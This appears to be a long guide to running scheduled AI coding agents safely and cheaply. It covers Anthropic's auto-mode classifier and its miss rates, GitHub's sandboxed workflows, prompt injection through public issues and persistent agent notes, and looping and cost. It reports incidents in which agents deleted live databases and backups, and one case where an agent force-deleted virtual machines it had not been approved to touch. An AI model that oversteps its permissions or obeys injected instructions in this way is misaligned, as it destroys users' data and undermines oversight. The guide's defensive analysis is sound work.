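A new Anthropic cloud job can use every service its owner has connected, except any the owner removes. Suppose a developer has connected Linear, Slack and a customer database for daytime work. The nightly bug fixer could read from and write to all three, although it needs only Linear. The network list doesn't restrict these connections because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

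The job's Slack messages and Linear tickets appear under the owner's name, just as its pull requests do. Colleagues who get an odd message at 2:10 may not realise an agent wrote it.

A job that runs under its owner's account also gets the owner's exemptions. GitHub can block direct changes to a branch, but many teams let administrators bypass the rule, and a job running as an administrator can bypass it too. Anthropic's automatic checks allow an agent to push ordinary changes to any branch of its repository, including the main one. The separate `claude/` branch is only a default, so the main branch needs a protection rule with no exceptions.

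### A second model that says yes or no

Anthropic's cloud jobs normally run in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the owner. The owner's permission rules apply first. Most file reads, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and network requests. By default, it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, releases to the live system, merging a pull request that no person has approved, and disabling CI checks.

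According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and hostile text in a file can't reach it directly. But the classifier also has less information. If an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

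An owner can add restrictions in the prompt, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce them. But it rereads them from the session each time, so a restriction can be lost if a long session drops the message that contained it. A deny rule in the settings lasts for the whole run.

Anthropic has published four measurements of how often the classifier misses dangerous actions:

| Test in 2026 | Dangerous actions missed |
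|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| 1,000 constructed attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| One dangerous command in each of 1,053 test sessions | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% |

The real actions are the most relevant to an ordinary job, but there are only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the request as permitting more than it did. A job with a vague prompt runs this risk every night. For example, the classifier might treat "clean up the PR" as approval for a force push, which overwrites a branch's history.

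In the 1,053 sessions, each paid tester also saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. But a scheduled job running overnight usually has no reviewer at all, and a check that catches 89 per cent of dangerous actions is much better than none. If a job attempted one dangerous action a month, about one every nine months would still get through.

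### Agents that can only ask

GitHub's agentic workflows avoid most of these judgements because the agent cannot change anything on GitHub. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design based on the assumption that the agent will try to misuse its access. The agent works in a container behind a firewall and can read the repository, but it holds no access keys. Other programs keep the keys for the model provider and outside tools, and pass the agent's requests along.

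When the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it submits a request. The system stores the request until the agent has exited and then processes it in several steps:

1. It checks that the team has allowed this kind of output for this workflow.
2. It checks the number of requests against a limit, such as three pull requests per run.
3. It removes passwords and unwanted content, such as web addresses.
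4. A separate job looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains.
5. Another job, which does have permission to write, carries out the requests that pass.

The two o'clock job would need only one type of output, a draft pull request, with a limit of one. If the agent wrongly concluded that it should delete a branch, it would have no way to request the deletion, so no model would have to judge whether the deletion was safe.

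The design can't guarantee that an allowed output is good. A pull request with a subtle flaw may pass every check, so pull requests still need review. GitHub warns that teams must separately review any custom steps and outside services they add, because these may bypass the standard protections. GitHub opens the pull request only after the agent has exited, so a later run has to make any repairs that the CI results call for.

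### Instructions from strangers

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public repository. If a scheduled job reads those issues to find bugs to fix, strangers write part of what the agent reads. This makes prompt injection possible, because the model receives both the owner's instructions and the strangers' text as words, and nothing reliably marks which words it should obey.

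Comments, web pages and outside libraries create the same risk. Czarniak advises security teams to treat the code they scan as untrusted, because a library may contain text meant to make the scanner ignore a vulnerability. Few teams seem to prepare for this in writing. Only 9.4 per cent of the instruction files that Khelifi and colleagues labelled mention prompt injection.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched 13,392 workflows for places where an outsider's text could steer an agent or a later script. They confirmed 496 exploitable cases, about one for every 27 workflows, and 343 of these were previously unknown. They reported 187 to the projects and received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24.

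The consequences depend on what the workflow can do. In some cases an outsider could only put the wrong label on an issue, while in others the agent could run commands or edit the repository. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which an injection through an issue made it possible to publish an unauthorised software package.

The rate doesn't apply directly to scheduled jobs, because the search tracked text that arrives with the event that starts a workflow, such as a new issue. A scheduled agent usually fetches issues after it starts, and the search wasn't designed to count that route. The researchers found that only 21 of 1,033 AI-related building blocks for GitHub Actions let a team restrict who can trigger them. Such a restriction wouldn't protect a scheduled job, because the timer starts it no matter who wrote the issue.

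Models differ in how well they resist injection attacks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex. Both companies have since released newer models. The test is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks with no extra safeguards. Only 0.09 per cent succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that figure covers the same three models.

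Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. At 5.83 per cent per attempt, an attacker making 30 independent attempts would have about an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again, but the attacker can change the text after each failure.

### Text that acts again later

A developer watching an agent might notice it opening files unrelated to the bug and stop it. During a night run nobody is watching, and the same issue may still be in the queue the next night. The worst case is that the agent copies the hostile instruction into its own notes or its list of scheduled tasks. Old notes can mislead a later run by accident, but here an outsider has chosen what the later run will do, and deleting the original issue no longer removes the instruction.

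Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested this with five models in a simulated personal assistant that kept notes and ran on a timer. They measured separately how often the agent saved a hostile instruction and how often it later acted on one. GPT-5.4 saved 3 per cent of the instructions aimed at the timer's task list, while Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, saved 93 per cent. Once an instruction was on that list, the agents usually followed it in each of five later sessions, with no clear decline.

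For the more resistant models, the second finding is based on very few cases. GPT-5.4 saved one of 30 instructions to the timer's list, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved three. Most of the tasks were also office work, such as email and banking, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, it makes sense that the instructions don't fade, because the file stays the same from night to night unless someone edits it.

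Xu and colleagues tried three defences that relied on telling the model to be careful. A general warning about stored text sharply reduced how often two of the models saved the instructions, but it didn't help Qwen3. Agents invited to inspect their notes and remove anything suspicious removed nothing. Marking the notes as untrusted rarely changed what the agents did with instructions they had already saved.

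The surrounding software can enforce a stricter rule. It could prevent a job that reads strangers' text from writing notes or creating timers, or require a person to approve each new note before a later run reads it. Under Anthropic's default rules in March 2026, the classifier was already supposed to block an agent that tried to install a cron job. An owner who has one of Cursor's agents read public issues should consider turning off its notes.

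### A database deleted in nine seconds

Agents can also do serious damage when nobody is trying to mislead them. PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company was using Cursor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes a problem that should have stayed in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing.

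The agent decided that deleting a storage volume would help. It found an access key on the user's machine and sent one request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data. According to the agent's later explanation, it had guessed how volumes worked across the two environments and hadn't checked. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits what happened.

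The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, because they were on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data.

Jeremy Crane, the founder, was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026). A person can interrupt a long series of bad steps, but here a single request did the damage. The agent's instructions didn't prevent it either, because the rule it later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that stores code history, and this was a web request to a cloud provider.

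A narrower key would have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The key on the machine covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered keys limited to one project and one environment. Railway would have refused the request if the key had covered only staging.

A delay would have prevented the loss even with the wrong key. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs. Crane blamed Railway's system more than the model, while Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, focuses on how agents misread their tasks. Both identify the broad key and the immediate deletion as weaknesses.

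PocketOS was lucky that Railway kept other copies off site. Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was also lucky after Claude Code deleted a live database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had made the real system look like duplicates that the agent could safely remove. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than the older GPT-5.5, though still rarely. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case from OpenAI's own tests. A user had approved removing three named virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others and force-deleted the work on them without asking.

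### A stalled run or a lasting loss

Tight permissions can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so a run with 100 such actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block. One false block rarely ends a run, because the agent can usually try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, a cloud job stops and waits for an answer. A job that needs a blocked action, such as releasing a build to a test server, could reach that limit every night.

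Claude Code's command-line program now skips a blocked action and carries on when there is no person or other program to answer its questions. In March, repeated blocks ended the run. The agent may now finish the rest of the task, but the run can also end normally with an essential step missing, so the job should list every refused action in its morning report.

As an invented example, suppose tight permissions stop one run in ten, and each stopped run wastes an hour. Over 260 runs a year, 26 hours are lost. Suppose loose permissions stop nothing but let one run in 1,000 do damage that takes 200 hours to repair. The average loss is then 52 hours a year, twice as much. Yet the owner would have a 77 per cent chance of having no incident in the first year, and might conclude that loose permissions were safe.

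If every deletion could be undone and repairs took four hours, the average time lost to loose permissions would fall to about one hour a year, and tight permissions would no longer justify the stalled runs they cause. It makes sense to let the agent act freely where the owner can undo its mistakes and to withhold access elsewhere. Inside a disposable container, the two o'clock job can edit files and run tests without asking anyone. It needs access to Linear and permission to open one draft pull request, but it doesn't need the customer database or a key to the live system.

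Some jobs have to change things that are hard to restore, such as records in a live database. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even with the classifier on, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A scheduled job can prepare such a change overnight, test it on a copy and leave the command for a person to run in the morning.

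## What scheduled runs cost and why bills run away

A job that can't damage anything can still run up a large bill. Its monthly cost is:

monthly cost = runs × average model cost per run + CI minutes × price per minute

The average doesn't separate runs that find work from runs that find none. Suppose an hourly job runs 720 times in 30 days and finds a bug to fix in 60 of them. The figures below are invented and use a price of one cent per CI minute.

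| Runs | Number | Model cost | CI cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With work | 60 | $120 ($2.00 each) | $6 (10 minutes each) | $126 |
| Without work | 660 | $99 ($0.15 each) | $33 (5 minutes each) | $132 |

An empty run costs less than a tenth as much as a productive one, but empty runs are so common that they make up just over half of the $258 bill. The formula leaves out reviewers' wages.

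Each run of a GitHub agentic workflow realistically uses at least five CI minutes. According to GitHub's *Billing*, a typical run has a short job that checks whether to go ahead (10 to 30 seconds) and a job for the agent (1 to 15 minutes), and each needs about a minute and a half of set-up. GitHub rounds each job's time up to a whole minute. By these figures, a weekly digest would use at least 20 CI minutes over four runs, though GitHub's *Cost Management* estimates about one minute a month.

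### Paying again for the same history

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so on each turn (one request and the model's response), the software around the agent resends the instructions and everything so far, including files, error messages and the model's earlier replies. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). If a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored work on that text, and it charges much less for these cached tokens.

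GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) works through the price of one small request:

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 600 | $3.00 | $0.00180 |
| Cached input | 400 | $0.30 | $0.00012 |
| Input saved to the cache | 50 | $3.75 | $0.00019 |
| Output | 200 | $15.00 | $0.00300 |
| Reasoning | 25 | $15.00 | $0.00038 |

The total is about half a cent. Some providers report the first two rows together as 1,000 input tokens. Software that prices all 1,000 at the full rate and then adds the cached tokens again overstates the cost by 22 per cent.

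Cached tokens are cheap, but a long session reads a great many of them. If each turn adds *m* tokens to the conversation, the model reads *m* tokens on the first turn, 2*m* on the second and so on. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), a project whose agents averaged about 55 turns, gives the total over *T* turns:

tokens read = *m* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

The table applies this to an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn, at the input prices above. It excludes the cost of output and the small surcharge for saving to the cache.

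| Turns | Tokens read | Cost without a cache | Cost with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.33 | $0.09 |
| 50 | 2,550,000 | $7.65 | $1.04 |
| 100 | 10,100,000 | $30.30 | $3.57 |

Going from 50 turns to 100 multiplies the cost by about 3.4 even with the cache.

In two records of real use, most input tokens also came from the cache. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Cached input made up 94.8 per cent of the 0.99 billion tokens used, and the model read about 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote. At a company described in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), 99.3 per cent of 15.31 billion input tokens came from the cache, and caching cut the bill by 88.6 per cent.

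Cached input can be the largest item on the bill, even at a discount. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) priced 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions from another study in *Context Has a Price*. Cached input made up 61 per cent of the cost, new input 28 per cent and output 11 per cent.

In the engineer's sessions, the cached text per turn grew 5.3-fold over a whole session but only 1.4-fold within a single task. Most of the growth was text carried over from earlier tasks, which a nightly job avoids if it starts in a fresh session and does one task.

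GitHub recommends handling all the waiting items in one scheduled run, so that they share the same opening instructions. This works for short tasks, but the cost of a long task also includes the history of every task before it in the run. The next table compares batching with separate runs for ten tasks, assuming 10,000 tokens of opening instructions and the same prices and growth as before.

| Ten tasks | One shared session | Ten separate sessions |
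|---|---|---|
| One turn each | $0.14 | $0.36 |
| Five turns each | $1.21 | $0.78 |

Batching makes labelling issues much cheaper, but bugs are cheaper to fix in separate sessions. Ten separate runs would also mean paying for CI set-up ten times. A single run can start a new agent for each long task, as Holloran's does, so that set-up is paid for only once.

The cost of any one run is hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 real GitHub issues four times. The most expensive of the four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off, and the expensive attempts more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. All the models underestimated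 their token use when asked to predict it in advance. They date from 2025, so newer models may estimate better, but a job's past runs are a safer basis for a budget.

### How GitHub cut the cost of its own workflows

GitHub runs hundreds of agentic workflows in its own repositories. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Agentic Workflows* describes how it began cutting their token use systematically in April 2026. Different agents kept logs in different formats, so the engineers measured token use at the proxy, the program that passes each agent's requests to the model provider. The proxy now records the model, the time and the number of tokens of each type for every request.

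Two new agents read these records every day. The Auditor reports the most expensive workflows and flags unusual runs, such as an 18-turn run of a workflow that normally takes four. The Optimizer then reads the flagged workflow's instructions and logs, and opens an issue proposing specific changes.

To compare runs on different models, GitHub used a weighted count called effective tokens:

effective tokens = model factor × (new input + 0.1 × cached input + 4 × output)

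The factor is 0.25 for Anthropic's small Haiku model, 1 for Sonnet and 5 for Opus. Moving a workflow from Sonnet to Haiku therefore counts as a 75 per cent saving even if token use stays the same.

The most common source of waste was unused tools. An agent's software normally sends a description of every available tool with every request, and 40 GitHub tools add 10 to 15 kilobytes per turn. If the agent uses only two of them, the other 38 descriptions still add to the bill. The agent in another workflow, the Glossary Maintainer, called a repository search 342 times in one run, although its task was only to scan local file changes.

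Agents also spent many turns fetching data that they always needed, such as the list of changed files. GitHub moved this fetching into ordinary commands that run before the agent starts and save the results in files. GitHub changed nine of the 12 workflows in the trial and reports savings for the five that had at least eight runs both before and after the changes.

| Workflow | Fall in effective tokens | Main change described |
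|---|---|---|
| Auto-Triage Issues | 62% | Ordinary commands fetch issue data and labels |
| Smoke Claude | 59% | Fewer tools and a switch to Haiku |
| Security Guard | 43% | No model for changes outside sensitive files |
| Community Attribution | 37% | Not explained |
| Daily Compiler Quality | 19% | Not explained |

Removing eight unused GitHub tools from Community Attribution made no difference, because their descriptions were a small part of what the model read. A sixth workflow, Contribution Check, used 5 per cent more effective tokens after its changes. GitHub attributes the increase to larger pull requests, because the share of runs handling large ones rose from 39 to 65 per cent. A similar change in workload could have made some of the five savings look larger than they were, since GitHub compared different weeks of work on live repositories. GitHub also couldn't measure whether the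 agents' output was still as good. For one test workflow, it checked only indirect signs, such as the number of turns per run, which stayed stable.

The savings in money were modest. GitHub estimates that Auto-Triage Issues saved 7.8 million effective tokens over 109 runs. In June, GitHub replaced this measure with AI credits worth one cent each, and *Effective Tokens replaced by AI Credits* (GitHub, 2026) converts old limits at 10,000 effective tokens per credit. At that rate, the workflow saved $7.80, or about 7 cents a run. At $3 per million tokens, the input price in GitHub's example, it saved about $23. With 6.8 runs a day, the two estimates come to about $180 and $530 a year. GitHub doesn't report what the Auditor and the Optimizer cost, but they are easier to justify for a team with hundreds of workflows than for one with three.

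The most expensive workflow in the project had a simpler fault. It copied test files to a temporary folder and tried to compile them there, but its permissions allowed the compiler to run only on files inside the project. After every attempt failed, the agent spent 64 turns reading source code to work out what the compiler would have reported. Correcting the permission rule ended the loop.

### Loops that never count their attempts

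That agent eventually stopped, but nothing guarantees that some programs will. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such programs in 6,549 public Python repositories that use agent frameworks, which are ready-made components for building agents. Their tool traced each path by which a program could return to an earlier model or tool call and checked whether a firm limit covered it. The tool flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 68 of them, in 47 projects, had no limit covering the whole loop.

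The largest group, with 17 cases, consisted of retries. In one project, LiteRAG, the program asks a model for a plan and tries to read the reply. If the reply is malformed, the program discards the error and asks again. In simplified form, with a corrected version below it:

```
NO LIMIT
success = false
while not success:
    ask the model for a plan
    if the plan is readable and acceptable:
        success = true

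WITH A LIMIT
success = false
attempts = 0
while not success and attempts < 3:
    attempts = attempts + 1
    ask the model for a plan
    if the plan is readable and acceptable:
        success = true
if not success:
    stop and alert the owner
```

The first version stops only when the model returns a correctly formatted reply, so it loops forever if the model makes the same formatting mistake every time. If each request takes 20 seconds and costs five cents, a loop that starts at 2 a.m. would make 1,260 requests by 9 a.m., at a cost of $63. The second version would stop after three requests, at a cost of 15 cents.

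A loop costs more if each attempt lengthens the conversation. When an example assistant from NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds a request for "a real output" to the history and sends everything again. The conversation grew in this way in 19 of the 68 cases.

A limit can also be in the wrong place. If an agent may take at most 20 turns per attempt, but a checking program restarts it whenever the result fails a test, the total number of turns is still unlimited.

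Hou and colleagues read the code but didn't run it, so the 68 cases are programs that could loop forever, not recorded bills. The 47 projects are only 0.7 per cent of the sample, but the true share is probably somewhat higher, because a comparison with two other methods found seven cases the tool had missed. The findings matter most to teams that write their own loop around a model, since the large scheduling products have their own limits.

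*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test in which six agents ran for two weeks with email accounts, chat, memory and a shell while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The results included uncontrolled use of resources, and one of the eleven main case studies is about agents that wasted resources in a loop. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, the test shows that such waste can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

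The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If each of the 1,440 check-ins in 30 days reads 20,000 tokens at $3 per million, an agent costs about $86 a month before it does any work. Caching might not reduce this much, because some caches expire after five minutes, well before the next check-in. The timers were also faulty and scheduled tasks often failed to start, so an owner can pay for useless check-ins and still have an important task fail to run.

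### Limits on turns, time, tokens and money

Most products let an owner limit a run in more than one way, and each kind of limit leaves a gap.

| Limit on | Stops | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | An agent that keeps trying | A few very large requests |
| Time | A stuck command, rising CI minutes | Several agents spending quickly in parallel |
| Tokens | A conversation that grows too long | A switch to a more expensive model |
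| Money | High spending of any kind | Errors in the price list, a job that runs too often |

A spending limit is the most useful limit for controlling a bill, but it works best with the other limits. A command that hangs for six hours uses no tokens, so only a time limit would stop it. The software can't calculate the full cost of a response until the model has finished it, so a run may end slightly over its spending limit. GitHub advises users of its command-line agent to set session limits above 30 credits, because most model calls cost more than 20. At that price, a limit of 1,000 credits allows fewer than 50 calls.

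GitHub says each run of an agentic workflow has a default limit of 1,000 credits ($10). With this limit alone, an hourly job that reached it every time would spend $7,200 in 30 days. The specification of 9 June 2026 adds a second default limit of 5,000 credits ($50) per workflow in any 24 hours. The software checks this total before a run starts, so a workflow that has spent $49.50 can still begin a run that takes it to nearly $60. With both limits in force, the hourly job could spend between $1,500 and $1,800 in 30 days. It could reach $7,200 only if someone had raised or disabled the daily limit, or if the team was still using a workflow file that predates it.

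The daily limit applies to each workflow separately, so 20 workflows could together cost $1,000 a day. It also doesn't apply to runs that people start by hand.

Some teams remove the limits on purpose. In June, jonathanpeppers (2026) turned off the daily limit for two workflows, following a similar change in one of Microsoft's .NET repositories. Turning off the per-run limit as well caused a login error, so jonathanpeppers set that limit to 100 million credits ($1 million) instead.

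A mistake in units can have a similar effect. The sample settings in GitHub's *Governance* limit a run to "5M" credits, or $50,000. An earlier sample used the same number for effective tokens, which made the limit only $5. The new figure looks like a leftover from the old unit, and a team that copied it would have almost no protection.

Spending limits set for individual users may not cover a scheduled job. GitHub ignores these limits when an organisation pays for the runs directly, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*. The organisation can set its own budget, but news.baeke.info (2026) warns that charges continue past it unless an administrator has turned on a separate setting that stops usage at the limit.

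GitHub suggests setting a workflow's limit at the highest cost of its last five runs. If costs vary at random, the next run has a one-in-six chance of costing more than any of the previous five, so this limit would often stop legitimate work. A stopped run still costs money and may produce nothing useful. Two or three times the highest recent cost would be a better starting point.

### When the allowance runs out

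On a subscription, scheduled runs in Anthropic's cloud use the same allowance as their owner's daytime sessions, so a long afternoon of coding can leave too little for that night's job. Once the allowance runs out, Anthropic rejects further runs until it resets. If the account has usage credits turned on, the runs continue and Anthropic charges for the extra use. The service also refuses schedules more frequent than once an hour, which prevents a typing error from starting a job every minute.

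GitHub's Copilot plans changed to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026, according to Qt's *How to reduce AI token usage in enterprise agentic development workflows*. Each plan now includes a monthly allotment of credits. If a plan includes 3,000 credits and a nightly job uses 150, the credits last 20 nights. For the remaining ten nights of the month, either the owner pays another $15 or the job stops running. If the job is a security scan, missing ten nights may matter more than the $15, so the owner needs an alert when the scans stop.

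### Waking the model only when something has changed

The cheapest way to handle an empty run is to avoid starting the agent. An ordinary script can look for new work and call the model only if it finds some:

```
ask the issue tracker for open bugs without a pull request
if the request failed:
    alert the owner
else if the list is empty:
    record "0 bugs waiting" and stop
else:
    start the agent with the list
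```

The check for a failed request keeps the script from treating an error as an empty list. GitHub's agentic workflows have settings that run this kind of check in the short job before the agent starts. In the hourly example, an empty run would then cost about two cents instead of 20, and the monthly bill would fall from $258 to $139.

Such a rule can also skip risky changes, as file lists do in human review. A team could find out what the rule in GitHub's Security Guard misses by sending the model a random sample of the skipped changes.

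Haiku costs about a quarter as much per token as Sonnet, and GitHub recommends small models for labels, summaries and other routine work. If each attempt costs a quarter as much, the small model costs less per success as long as it succeeds more than a quarter as often. This holds only if a reliable test can reject the failures, since otherwise people have to find them. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because some models use more tokens for the same work. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same 500 issues.

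Removing old text from a conversation can raise the bill. The cache works only up to the first difference between two requests, so deleting something near the start means paying full price once for everything after it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an agent deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the deletion adds a one-time cost equal to 4,500 new tokens and saves the equivalent of 100 on each later request, so it takes 45 more requests to break even.

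In one set of experiments, a common method that hides all but the last ten tool results cut costs by 19 and 25 per cent for two models when there was no cache discount. When cached text was a tenth of the normal price, it raised costs by 116 and 87 per cent. At the same cache price, giving the agent useful code at the start reduced searching by 18 to 34 per cent but raised costs by 33 to 42 per cent, with no measurable gain in solved tasks. The researchers ran open models themselves and calculated the costs from tokens. A team can test a change like this on its own job by comparing the bill for a few dozen runs before and after.

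### Replaying a recorded run

A more radical design uses the model only on the first run. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) describes software that records every tool call an agent makes on that run and turns the recording into a fixed list of steps, with blanks for things that change, such as the date. Later runs fill in the blanks and repeat the steps without a model. The paper claims a 99 per cent success rate and 99 per cent fewer tokens.

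The token figure comes mostly from arithmetic. The first run uses 1,050 tokens, and the comparison assumes that every ordinary run would use 500. After *N* runs, the saving is:

saving = 1 − 1,050 / (500 × *N*)

A job that runs every half hour reaches savings of 99.85 per cent in a month. A daily job reaches 93 per cent in a month and needs 210 runs, or about seven months, to reach 99 per cent. Any method that stops using the model after one run would produce similar savings.

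The evidence for the success rate is weaker. In 100 replays, the software called the same tools in the same order, but the researchers don't report checking whether each result was correct. If the first run contains a mistake that the checks miss, every replay will repeat it.

The method also doesn't fit most coding work. The main test was a task that looks up the weather and writes it to a file. The software rejects recordings in which the agent edited an existing file, and it can't choose between steps based on what it finds. The two o'clock job has to edit existing files and choose its steps this way, because the bug is different each night. For such jobs, the software falls back on the model every time and saves nothing.

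Some parts of a coding job repeat exactly, such as downloading the bug list, counting the entries and posting a summary. GitHub saved 62 per cent on Auto-Triage Issues by moving steps like these out of the agent and using it only for the steps that need judgement. A team can get much of the benefit by asking a model to write an ordinary script for the repetitive part. Unlike a recording, a script can handle different cases, and a person can review it before the first run.

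### Falling prices and rising use

Suppose the cost of model work of a given quality falls 13-fold in a year. A nightly job that costs $100 a month now would then cost about $8 a month, but only if its owner moves to a cheaper model that does the job equally well. An owner who always chooses the newest and strongest model may get better work but pay as much as before.

Increased use can easily cancel out the saving. If the $8 job runs every hour instead of every night, the bill rises to about $185. Harder tasks also raise the bill, because they take more turns and the model reads a longer history on each turn.

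A dollar limit also becomes looser as prices fall. If a normal run costs $2, a $10 limit stops a faulty run once it has spent as much as five normal runs. If a normal run costs 15 cents, the same limit lets a faulty run spend as much as about 67 normal runs. The owner should lower the limit whenever the job moves to a cheaper model.

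## Whether the work is worth its cost

A job with a small model bill can still be expensive, because people have to read what it produces and fix what it gets wrong. The cost per useful change includes their time and counts only changes that somebody needed:

cost per useful change = (model and machine cost + review cost + repair cost) / changes both merged and needed

Merged changes are easy to count, but someone has to judge which ones the team needed. A reasonable test is whether anyone would have asked for the change if the job hadn't proposed it.

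### Reading costs more than running

Suppose a job runs on 22 nights a month at $4 a run and opens one pull request each time. The runs cost $88. If each pull request takes 20 minutes to review, at $90 an hour, the reviews cost another $660. If the team merges 60 per cent of the pull requests, a fairly ordinary rate for agents, it gets about 13 merged changes at $57 each. If it needs only half of those changes, each useful one costs about $113.

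| Change to the example | Cost per useful change |
|---|---|
| None | $113 |
| Model price halved | $107 |
| Review time halved | $63 |
| 80% merged instead of 60% | $85 |
| Every merged change needed | $57 |
| Repairs included | $149 |

Halving the model's price saves 6 per cent, while halving review time saves 44 per cent. Switching from a $4 model to a $1 model saves $3 a run, which pays for two minutes of a reviewer's time. If the cheaper model's pull requests take three minutes longer to read, the switch loses money. Agents seem to differ in how much review their pull requests take. Kraishan found that Copilot's drew the most human reviews and requests for changes among the five agents compared.

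The last row assumes that one in ten merged changes later needs two hours of repair. The two hours are a guess, but one in ten is within the range of revert rates Kraishan found for the five agents.

Unneeded changes take as long to review as needed ones, so choosing tasks beforehand can save more than it costs. Suppose someone skims each issue for three minutes and rejects half, so that the job works only on tasks the team needs. This adds $9 to each run but cuts the cost of a useful change from $113 to about $72.

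If a developer made the change by hand, a colleague would still need 20 minutes to review it. At $113 per useful change, the scheduled job is cheaper only for work that would take the developer more than about 56 minutes.

Bertram (2026), in *Copilot Agent Mode vs. Cloud Agent*, does a similar calculation for GitHub Copilot, dividing the total cost of credits, CI minutes and reviewers' hours by the number of merged pull requests, whether or not anyone needed them. Bertram's illustrative team merges 40 pull requests a week with 60 hours of review, or an hour and a half each. At $90 an hour, that comes to $135 per pull request, compared with $50 in the example above. With Bertram's review time, a useful change would cost about $283 if the team needed half of what it merged. An agent that added 23 per cent more pull requests would require about 14 more hours of review a week.

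Bertram recommends checking whether reviewers have time to review more pull requests before delegating the backlog to AI jobs. The best candidates are issues that a person can specify in 200 words and whose fixes a command can verify in under 20 minutes. An issue described only as "improve logging" gets the lowest score.

Insight Tech APAC (2026), a consultancy's blog, measures the cost of a merged feature when a model reviews the work. The agent revises until the reviewing model approves the feature or the agent gives up. Using the same reviewing model throughout makes agents easier to compare. But a feature that passes may still need a person's time, and the test doesn't show whether a team would have wanted it.

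### What one company spent

He and colleagues give unusually detailed figures on one company's spending and results. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, to 44 a month. Tokens cost about $19 per pull request in April, but the roughly 18 extra pull requests cost about $45 each, even if the additional $814 in spending caused the whole increase. Neither figure includes the cost of review time.

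Given these figures, the claim that model prices hardly matter does not always hold. If a pull request in the first example cost $19 in tokens instead of $4, halving the model's price would cut the cost of a useful change by 19 per cent. The company set no limits on token use, so developers had little reason to economise.

He et al. estimate that AI raised the average developer's output of pull requests by about 50 per cent. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This is discouraging for backlog jobs, since old repositories tend to have the most neglected work. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain.

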